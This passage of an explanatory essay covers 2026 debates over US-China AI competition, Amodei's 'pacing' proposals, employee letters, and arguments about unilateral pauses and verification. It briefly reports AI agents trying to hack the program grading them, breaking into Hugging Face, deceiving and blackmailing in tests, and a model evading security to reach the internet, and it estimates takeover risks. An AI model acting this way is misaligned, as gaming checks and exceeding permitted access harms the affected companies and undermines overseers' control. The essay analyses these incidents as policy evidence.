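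Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's top leaders had not made it a national target. Government plans concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a giant state project. China had also begun work on a general AI law, supported a new association as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and published a plan for governing AI globally.

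Later evidence mostly supports this view. Transformer reports that China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably require. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies without giving one country decisive power. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were running "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient.

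Alexander describes a similar strategy, "fast follow", in the November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Alexander says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by using AI in factories, robots and drones. A government that expected superintelligence soon would be unlikely to accept that lag.

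Some evidence, however, suggests that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build it, though with far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious promise to explore ways of developing general AI. *The three main doctrines* also cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests that the government may not see AI as an ordinary industry.

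Some people in China who work on AI safety say that American rhetoric makes cooperation harder. They include the participant at the 2025 Shanghai meeting who complained about Trump's AI plan and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Ng told Transformer that the idea of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Alexander says the Chinese are having their own debate about whether they can put safety first without losing to the United States.

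Americans who work with Chinese scientists face pressure too. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for cooperation, the head of a group funded by Meta accused lawmakers like Sanders of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. These examples show that the rhetoric does harm, but the views of a few safety specialists are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

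The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that the United States must hurry because China is racing to build superintelligence. But the argument for a democratic lead can still be made without that claim, on the premise that Chinese developers would keep going if American ones stopped. In 2026 the Chinese developers were months behind, whatever their government intended.

China's apparent lack of interest in racing also weakens the security dilemma for now, because leaders who see AI as a technology like electricity have no reason to bomb data centres. American officials could change Chinese leaders' minds by insisting that the winner will rule the world. Rendall and colleagues think a real race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

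### Whether anyone can slow down

In December 2022, when Grace wrote about slowing AI, many people who worried about AI dismissed the idea as hopeless. Grace found this odd because the same people had spent years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, which seemed no easier.

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries avoid cloning people or altering their genes, even without an explicit agreement. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

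Coordination can therefore be less formal than a treaty. Grace points out that hardly anyone eats sand, and nobody has to enforce this, because people know it would be bad for them. If AI is dangerous enough to harm whoever builds it, much of the work of coordination is making sure governments know that. China could also make the first move. If American leaders are racing only because of China, Chinese leaders could propose a joint slowdown and expect them to accept.

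Most of Grace's examples, such as vaccines, were easier to restrain than AI because countries did not fear being conquered by a neighbour that had them. Weapons are a closer comparison, and the record of restraint there is mixed. Most countries have never built nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same problem with AI, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking.

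In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute made the first large public attempt at a slowdown. In an open letter, it asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No leading company announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. This is good evidence that appealing to companies isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what governments could achieve, because none of them tried.

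In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Developers could continue with weaker systems, but the ban might last for decades. The statement is only a few lines long and does not explain how to enforce the ban or persuade China to join.

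Governments might still agree to a ban out of self-interest if they would lose little by coming second, as in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* That condition may hold for Chinese leaders who see AI as an ordinary technology, though they may also see less need for a ban. It does not hold for American leaders who expect the winner to take everything.

The precedents and the two appeals make a joint slowdown a more realistic alternative to a democratic lead, so advocates of a lead can no longer assume that such a slowdown is impossible. But this evidence does not show that China would agree to one, or that the United States could safely slow down alone.

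### What safety rules would cost

Abiri argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation. American politicians often assume that any rule for AI companies helps China. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

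In the November 2025 essay, Alexander accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and tried to estimate how much safety rules would slow the United States down. The main bills at the time required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spent about $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively.

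A large company might need $25 million for its tests, and Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. If the rules added 2% to its costs, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years, and on that scale the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if they used up 10% of US computing power, the lead would shrink by only two to five weeks.

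Selling advanced chips to China would set the United States back far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that these sales could reduce the American advantage to about twofold, a loss of 8 to 17 months on the same scale. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, wanted looser chip controls. Alexander concludes that their real objection to safety rules isn't about China.

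The estimate is rough, since the 1% came from informal conversations. Alexander's conversion of computing power into time also seems to overstate the American lead, which Epoch AI measured at only four and a half months just after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. But if a tenfold advantage is worth less time than Alexander thought, the 2% is worth less time too.

Some rules might lengthen the lead. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft would hinder Chinese spies, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle. Other laws could do more harm. Alexander cites a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which burdens every school, hospital and small business that uses AI to make decisions. That could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is where China hopes to win.

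Tests and disclosure therefore hardly require a choice between safety and beating China. Alexander's figures don't cover a long halt, which would use up the lead over China even if safety tests cost very little. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss a complete pause want China to join it.

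## The 2026 calls to slow down

In February 2026 Amodei, the best-known advocate of a democratic lead, accepted in principle a slowdown that included China, provided each country could verify that the other was complying. He said this in a *New York Times* interview, reposted as *聽-讀 Dario Amodei shares his utopian — and dystopian — predictions* (2026). The concession was small, because he had written a month earlier that nobody had a good way to enforce such an agreement. In September he went much further. He called on AI companies in democratic countries to slow down, and he didn't make China's agreement a condition.

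### What happened over the summer

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. He wrote that this had made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

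Faster progress had been a reason to hurry, since it might make a lead last. In May, Anthropic had written that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". By September, Amodei was more worried that the leaders would not understand what they had built. Whether people see faster progress mainly as a bigger prize or a bigger danger depends on whether they trust companies to control their current systems.

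His other reason, the July attack on Hugging Face, made that trust harder to justify. OpenAI's agents had even tried to hack the program grading them. The deception and blackmail that Amodei described in January had happened in tests, whereas these agents broke into another company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, though this timeline is a guess, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he acknowledged that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he could not blame the attack on one careless company.

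### Warnings from employees

Many AI company employees had asked for a way to slow down before Amodei wrote his essay. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of such research.

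The signers wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks this let people sign who weren't convinced it was time to slow down. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The signatures are good evidence that senior researchers were worried, but weak evidence of what most employees thought.

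Nate Soares, who wants a treaty banning superintelligence, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He pointed out that its phrase "emerging risks" could refer to today's misbehaving agents or to a future AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the extra signatures. But the ambiguity put off an argument about how long a slowdown should last. Someone worried about today's agents might accept a few months to fix them, while Soares would want the slowdown to last until nobody had to fear extinction.

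By early September Pachocki had gone further than the letter. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with everyone's lives. His post drew more than 160 million views within four days, according to *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*, by the Chinese blogger 瓦砾村夫 (2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building these systems believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was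 correct and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's resignation. He didn't cite the resignation as a reason, and he wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months", so the resignation probably affected the essay's timing and reception more than its argument.

### The three steps

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm this. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order.

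The first step is to place independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access an employee has. They would check that the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other companies did, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

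Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models. But Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A company could also promise to slow down and then keep developing unreleased models at full speed, and nobody outside would know. Evaluators could detect this but couldn't stop it, so pacing also needs somebody with the power to enforce it.

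The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact to improve AI more slowly could closely resemble such an agreement.

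*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. There is reason for suspicion, because companies that meet to agree on a pace could also agree on standards too expensive for newcomers. A speed limit set by law would avoid this problem, because companies could obey it without coordinating with one another.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei compared a speed limit for AI to the US-Soviet talks that limited strategic weapons, according to *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

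The comparison with arms control is less encouraging than it sounds, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was far behind the other when they agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. Amodei wants China to accept a limit while it is behind and under export controls meant to keep it behind.

### What changed after January

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, calls the September essay a turning point. Amodei's recommendation about speed did change sharply, but most of his other positions stayed the same:

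| Question | January 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should democracies slow down? | Slightly at most, if chip controls hold rivals back | Yes |
| Should they stop? | No, the idea is untenable | No, it is "infeasible and undesirable" |
| Should they seek a deal with China? | Little hope of a general one; some hope on biological weapons | Yes, as far as each side can verify it |
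| Should they keep export controls? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the United States keep its lead? | Yes | Yes |

In January Amodei rejected a slowdown agreed among companies in democratic countries, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he proposed such a slowdown. He had changed his view of the danger and of how much companies could do with extra time, but he had no new evidence that China would slow down too.

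He still thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

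This is a fair argument about alignment research. A researcher can't learn why AI agents form destructive swarms until some agents do. AI also speeds up the research now, so a month of work probably achieves more than it did in 2023. But governments could also have used a pause to write laws, train inspectors and work out how to monitor chips, none of which requires a dangerous model. Three more years of work on tools like these would have been useful. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI.

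Anthropic's interests had changed too. A pause in 2023 would have left OpenAI's GPT-4 in the lead, whereas a slowdown in late 2026 would begin with Anthropic ahead. This gives Amodei a motive for saying that the right moment has come, though it doesn't make his reasons wrong.

### The responses

Altman and Musk agreed within a day. Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model's launch to strengthen safeguards. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support. In Huxiu's account, however, he endorsed stricter safety standards, which a company can adopt without slowing much.

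Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the supporters and notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay. A slowdown would reduce the other companies' need for the chips Nvidia sells. The supporters could easily agree at this stage because none of them had to act until their competitors did.

Parekh summarizes the first reactions of Washington and Beijing as "pass". According to Huxiu, Trump dismissed resistance to AI's rapid expansion as a conspiracy and said China would gain the most from it. In Huxiu's view, the White House was in a difficult position because voters were complaining about electricity bills, land use and jobs before the midterm elections.

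The administration did adopt some related ideas. In September it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, who welcomed both moves. Neither requires American companies to slow down, so both are consistent with Trump's opposition to a slowdown.

Li Yuhua's commentary in Huxiu shows how the proposal could look from China. Its title compares the plan to the Hongmen Banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser plotted to have the guest killed. Li argues that if China joins, it will have to accept tests, monitoring of computing power and outside inspection based on American industry standards, which could limit its ability to catch up. If China refuses, Li writes, Americans will say that it doesn't care about safety. Li also attributes a selfish motive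 to each company: Anthropic wants to profit from writing the rules, OpenAI needs relief from its enormous spending, and Musk wants time for xAI to catch up.

Li's worry about being locked into second place follows directly from what Amodei wrote, since Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. A Chinese official could notice this without being cynical. Li's commentary appeared on a private website, though, and is not the Chinese government's position.

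Several independent analysts in the United States were also unconvinced. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Trent thought that talk of slowing "the frontier" protected the companies already there from new competitors. Both criticisms apply much more to a private agreement between companies than to a law.

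Bauschard accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questioned the lead that Amodei wants to protect. He asked why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. The question is especially relevant to Amodei, who warns in the same essay that people may lose control. Amodei could answer that pacing is meant to prevent this, but that works only if the slowdown lasts long enough, even if that reduces the lead.

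### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. According to Lotz, Amodei told readers that the decision was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

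The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If each model helps build the next, waiting before using a new model for research adds a delay to every generation. Postponing pre-training adds only one delay, during which Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they have.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay each measure would cause. Delaying pre-training by about six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was somewhat low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from very uncertain distributions, but the large difference between the measures makes sense given how they work.

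Amodei proposed a longer wait for everyone in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published that day. He outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that if such a wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

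The law Amodei had suggested in mid-2026 would only have let the government block a model's release. He now wanted a law that would also let it block a company from training a model or using it internally. This matters because an unreleased model can still speed up the company's research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Unlike Anthropic's waiting period, which limits how fast AI improves, OpenAI's proposal limits how capable it can become. A capability limit could be much stricter, but only if somebody can measure superhuman intelligence reliably and the limit doesn't rise whenever a company is about to reach it. In September, OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security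 measures and accessed the internet without permission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of Amodei's legislative proposals but objects to the strategy behind them. Amodei believes Anthropic can lead the industry into a "race to the top" on safety, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for speeding those rivals up.

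### How each country could check the other

None of the November measures applies to Chinese companies. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic had written in an earlier report that a pause would be useful mainly if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. Any such arrangement would need to include both the United States and China.

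The two governments would first have to choose a limit that inspectors can measure. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap companies' computing power for AI research. He thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is still poor. An agency or a court could settle such a dispute within the United States, but no court has that authority over both the United States and China. This is a strong reason to base an international limit on something people can count.

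Computing power is the obvious thing to monitor. Each country could declare its large data centres, which are hard to hide, and let the other side count the chips in them. Smaller sites and smuggled chips would be harder to find. Years of export controls may have added to the difficulty, since a Chinese company that has bought banned chips has a strong reason to hide them. Inspectors would also have to track the growing number of chips that Huawei makes.

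Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a cap on research, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments. Inspectors would also need reliable records of what the chips were doing. A two-week waiting period would be even harder to verify, because the company has the same model on the same machines before and after the period ends. The only difference is whether the model is being used to develop its successor. An evaluator embedded in the company could see that difference, which satellite images would not show.

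Exchanging evaluators of this kind is much harder between rival countries than within one country. Someone with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn things that the US government wants to keep from China, and Chinese companies have secrets of their own. Each country could use its own evaluators, but then the other would have to trust them. Inspectors from neutral countries, or equipment that records how much research is happening without revealing its content, might reduce the problem. Someone would have to develop that equipment and convince both governments that nobody had tampered with it.

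Inspectors would also have to catch a violation before it made much difference. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, and one country secretly breaks the agreement for two months before the other finds out. In those two months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace, far more than the current American lead. So verification needs to improve as recursive self-improvement advances, which supports the employees' request to start building the tools before anyone needs them.

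The hotline between Washington and Beijing is a small first step. It lets each government tell the other about an accident, but it doesn't help either find out what the other wants to hide.

### Whether pacing uses the lead or gives it up

Aschenbrenner and Amodei had always said that one purpose of a democratic lead was to leave time for safety. In that sense, pacing, which some critics call a surrender to China, puts their argument into practice. Amodei still wants to keep the lead, and now wants to use some of the time it provides.

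By Lifland's estimates, the measures that Anthropic adopted in November would cause a delay of a few weeks. Even if every American company adopted them, the United States would keep most of a lead of several months. But Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work, which is longer than the American lead.

Suppose that, without pacing, American companies would reach a critical level of capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 18. If pacing delays the American companies by a year, they get there in 24 months, six months after Chinese companies working at their usual speed. For the United States to keep its six-month lead, Chinese companies would have to take 30 months, which means progressing at 60% of their usual speed.

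Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress to help with this. China might also slow down somewhat without these bills, since its companies would have fewer new American models to copy. Both effects are real, but nobody has shown that together they would cut China's speed by 40%, and Chinese companies stayed close behind American ones through several years of controls.

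Lifland therefore wants an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research before the talks partly to show that the United States was serious. Amodei rejects a pause and would pursue the agreement alongside the domestic slowdown. If China doesn't agree to slow down and the controls don't slow it enough, he will have to choose between the extra year and the American lead. He has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't cover the case where somebody could build it safely but would need more time than the lead allows.

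## The dispute over stopping alone

Some AI safety thinkers want Anthropic to stop now, whatever its competitors do. On 31 October 2026 Scott Alexander criticised them in *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). People were still replying in December.

Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that misalignment is a serious danger. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects the others to keep racing. Its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, even if they think their company is morally better than its rivals. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to continue. Alexander objects that SURA's advocates have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

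### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander's Plan A is to work for a global pause, and his Plan C is everything else. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of the version of Plan C that Alexander wants to keep possible, the worried companies get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

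Alexander prefers Plan A and wants people to pursue it. But he thinks it will probably fail, so if humanity survives, he sees a good chance that Plan C will be the reason.

The letters come from *AI 2040*, which compares several ways the United States could respond to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write it, had used similar letters a year earlier in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025). That paper ranked plans by the political will they needed, and put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most demanding plan and 75% if hardly anyone made an effort. In the 2025 version of Plan C, the leading company had two to nine months to spend on safety. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on people inside the companies. Alexander took a similar position a year later.

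*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the estimates that accompany the newer plans. Eli Lifland estimated the chances of avoiding a takeover, assuming that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of answers from Lifland and four co-authors.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and make AI research public | 72% | 3–15% |
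| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the longer lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American regulation slows progress by at least two months | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends at least a month of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development for years | No estimate | No separate estimate |

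Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

Alexander's Plan A combines Plans A and S, and his Plan C combines the rest. His Plan C therefore includes the ordinary race of Plan D, which the forecasters think is the most likely outcome, so it sounds more like a plan than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. A careful company that keeps going to carry out Plan C may therefore end up in Plan D.

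Alexander wrote parts of *AI 2040*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he says China might accept a deal because its leaders have their own reasons to fear fast AI progress and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. His earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, makes fun of people who keep objecting to a unilateral pause when the proposal is for a mutual one. By October 2026, however, some of his allies were proposing a unilateral pause.

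### Why a unilateral stop could backfire

Alexander argues that Plan A needs a worried public, politicians who understand the danger, and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs worried people in charge of the leading companies. In Mowshowitz's summary, SURA sacrifices Plan C to improve the odds of getting to try Plan A, and Alexander thinks it may not even improve those odds.

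SURA filters cautious people out of AI development, because only people who already fear misalignment will listen to it. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI didn't, OpenAI would lead. If the most worried tenth of OpenAI's researchers then quit, the rest would build the next model.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander. Decker argues that monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead over the trailing companies and some power over prices. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, and all of them would have to take more risks. The 2013 race model supports this, because in it a leader with a close rival chooses less safety. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would make a stop today premature. The AI company Mechanize sponsored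 the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to countries. If the United States restricted AI and China carried on, the country that took misalignment seriously would lose its influence over how people built superintelligence. It would also use up a lead it might need for a pause later, when AI was more dangerous.

But the two cases differ. If Anthropic stopped, an American rival could overtake it within weeks, whereas if Congress stopped every American company, the closest competitors would be Chinese and several months behind, which would leave some time for negotiations. The Chinese government would also find a national stop much harder to ignore than one company's decision. However, American officials have no power to slow Chinese companies if the talks fail, while they could regulate the American companies that overtook Anthropic.

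### When stopping alone improves the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving under a mutual pause, 0.6 if a careful company leads the race, and 0.4 if a careless one leads. Suppose also that a mutual pause can happen only if the careful company stops first.

If the careful company continues, the chance of survival is 0.6. If it stops, others join in with probability p, and the chance of survival is 0.9. Otherwise a careless company takes the lead, and the chance is 0.4. The overall chance of survival if the company stops is therefore 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.5p. This is more than 0.6 only if p is above 0.4, so the company should stop only if stopping has a better than 40% chance of bringing about a mutual pause.

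In general, the threshold is the harm of handing the lead to a careless company (0.6 − 0.4) divided by the difference between a mutual pause and a careless leader (0.9 − 0.4).

The threshold is higher if a mutual pause might happen even when the careful company keeps going. If the chance of that is 10%, continuing gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, and p has to be above 0.46.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who accept some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed under Plan C, that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help the campaign for a pause. The first assumption greatly affects the calculation. If a careful company's lead raises the chance of survival only from 0.4 to 0.42, the threshold falls from 40% to 4%. The second doesn't fit into the calculation, because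 someone who believes racing is wrong in itself would refuse to race even if racing improved the odds of survival.

Lifland's estimates for Plans A, C and D give a threshold of (40 − 25)/(72 − 25), or about 32%. This assumes that a careful company would use its lead to work on safety. If the company were twice as likely to race as in Plan D, the chance of avoiding a takeover while it led would fall to 30% and the threshold to about 11%.

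Members of the *AI 2040* team disagree so much about Plan C that their thresholds would be very different. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at about 30% under Plan C and 10% under Plan D, while Greenblatt puts it at about 80% and 55%. Individual estimates for Plan A run from 70% to 81%. The resulting threshold is about 30% for Kokotajlo and at least 96% for Greenblatt. These estimates don't all rest on the same assumptions, so the exact figures mean little. Still, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who worked on the same plan and both recommend a mutual slowdown, could reasonably give a careful company opposite advice about stopping alone.

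### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable. It moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to do the same, the company resumes training.

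A company that stops alone can decide for itself whether to stop only its largest training runs or smaller experiments on capabilities as well. This is far easier than getting several companies to agree on a definition, and the company can tighten its own definition later as others join. Stopping only the largest runs would not slow AI much, however, because much progress can continue between them. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

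A company that can resume after pausing loses much less if nobody follows. Suppose it loses only part of its lead, so that the chance of survival after a failed pause is 0.55 instead of 0.4. If p is the chance that others follow, pausing is better than continuing when 0.9p + 0.55(1 − p) is more than 0.6, which requires p to be above about 14%. If the company could pause without losing any of its lead, even a tiny chance that others would follow would be enough.

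But a temporary stop may also be less likely to spread, because rivals who know it will end can wait. Suppose a permanent stop has a 30% chance of spreading and a temporary one has a 20% chance. The permanent stop then gives a 0.55 chance of survival, which is worse than continuing, while the temporary one gives 0.62, which is slightly better than continuing. So Irving's proposal can be better than continuing even when rivals are unlikely to follow, as long as the pause is short enough for the company to recover most of its position.

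Alexander instead proposes that companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this is easier to ask for than stopping alone, even though no company has to give anything up until its rivals agree. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, usually from ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely act on. A company that stops alone doesn't have to make this judgement.

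A company that pauses alone must eventually check whether its rivals have stopped too, because it has to decide whether its own pause has failed. A rival might say it is considering a pause while its researchers carry on in private. The company could limit this problem by setting a date in advance, for example by promising to resume after three months unless at least one major competitor has stopped and let outsiders verify it.

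Lifland advises the United States to pause first, negotiate with China and resume only if the talks fail. This applies much the same idea to a country, and it has the same weakness, because Chinese negotiators could keep the talks going while Chinese companies caught up.

How likely others are to join also depends on whether they could trust one another. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a report by a Berkeley working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group assumed that world leaders would want to pause if they could be confident of catching cheats in time, and concluded that a pause of at least ten years would then be feasible. Under the group's proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models. Over time, new chips that can only run approved models would replace most or all of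 the old ones. Even someone who stole the new chips could not, in practice, use them to train a frontier model.

Weinberg had been sceptical about a pause because of the collective action problem. If the group is right, the main obstacle is political will. A unilateral stop is supposed to create that will, but the report doesn't show that it would.

### Resignations and the burden of proof

Mowshowitz agrees with more of *Against SURA* than the title of his reply suggests. He accepts that Plan A may fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C. But he expects more reasonable forms to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

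They disagree partly because Alexander assesses SURA as if everyone worried about AI followed it, while Mowshowitz asks what happens when a few more people do. If every worried employee left Anthropic at once, Plan C would probably end there. If one leaves and explains why, the company loses one researcher, but the public and politicians may take the danger more seriously.

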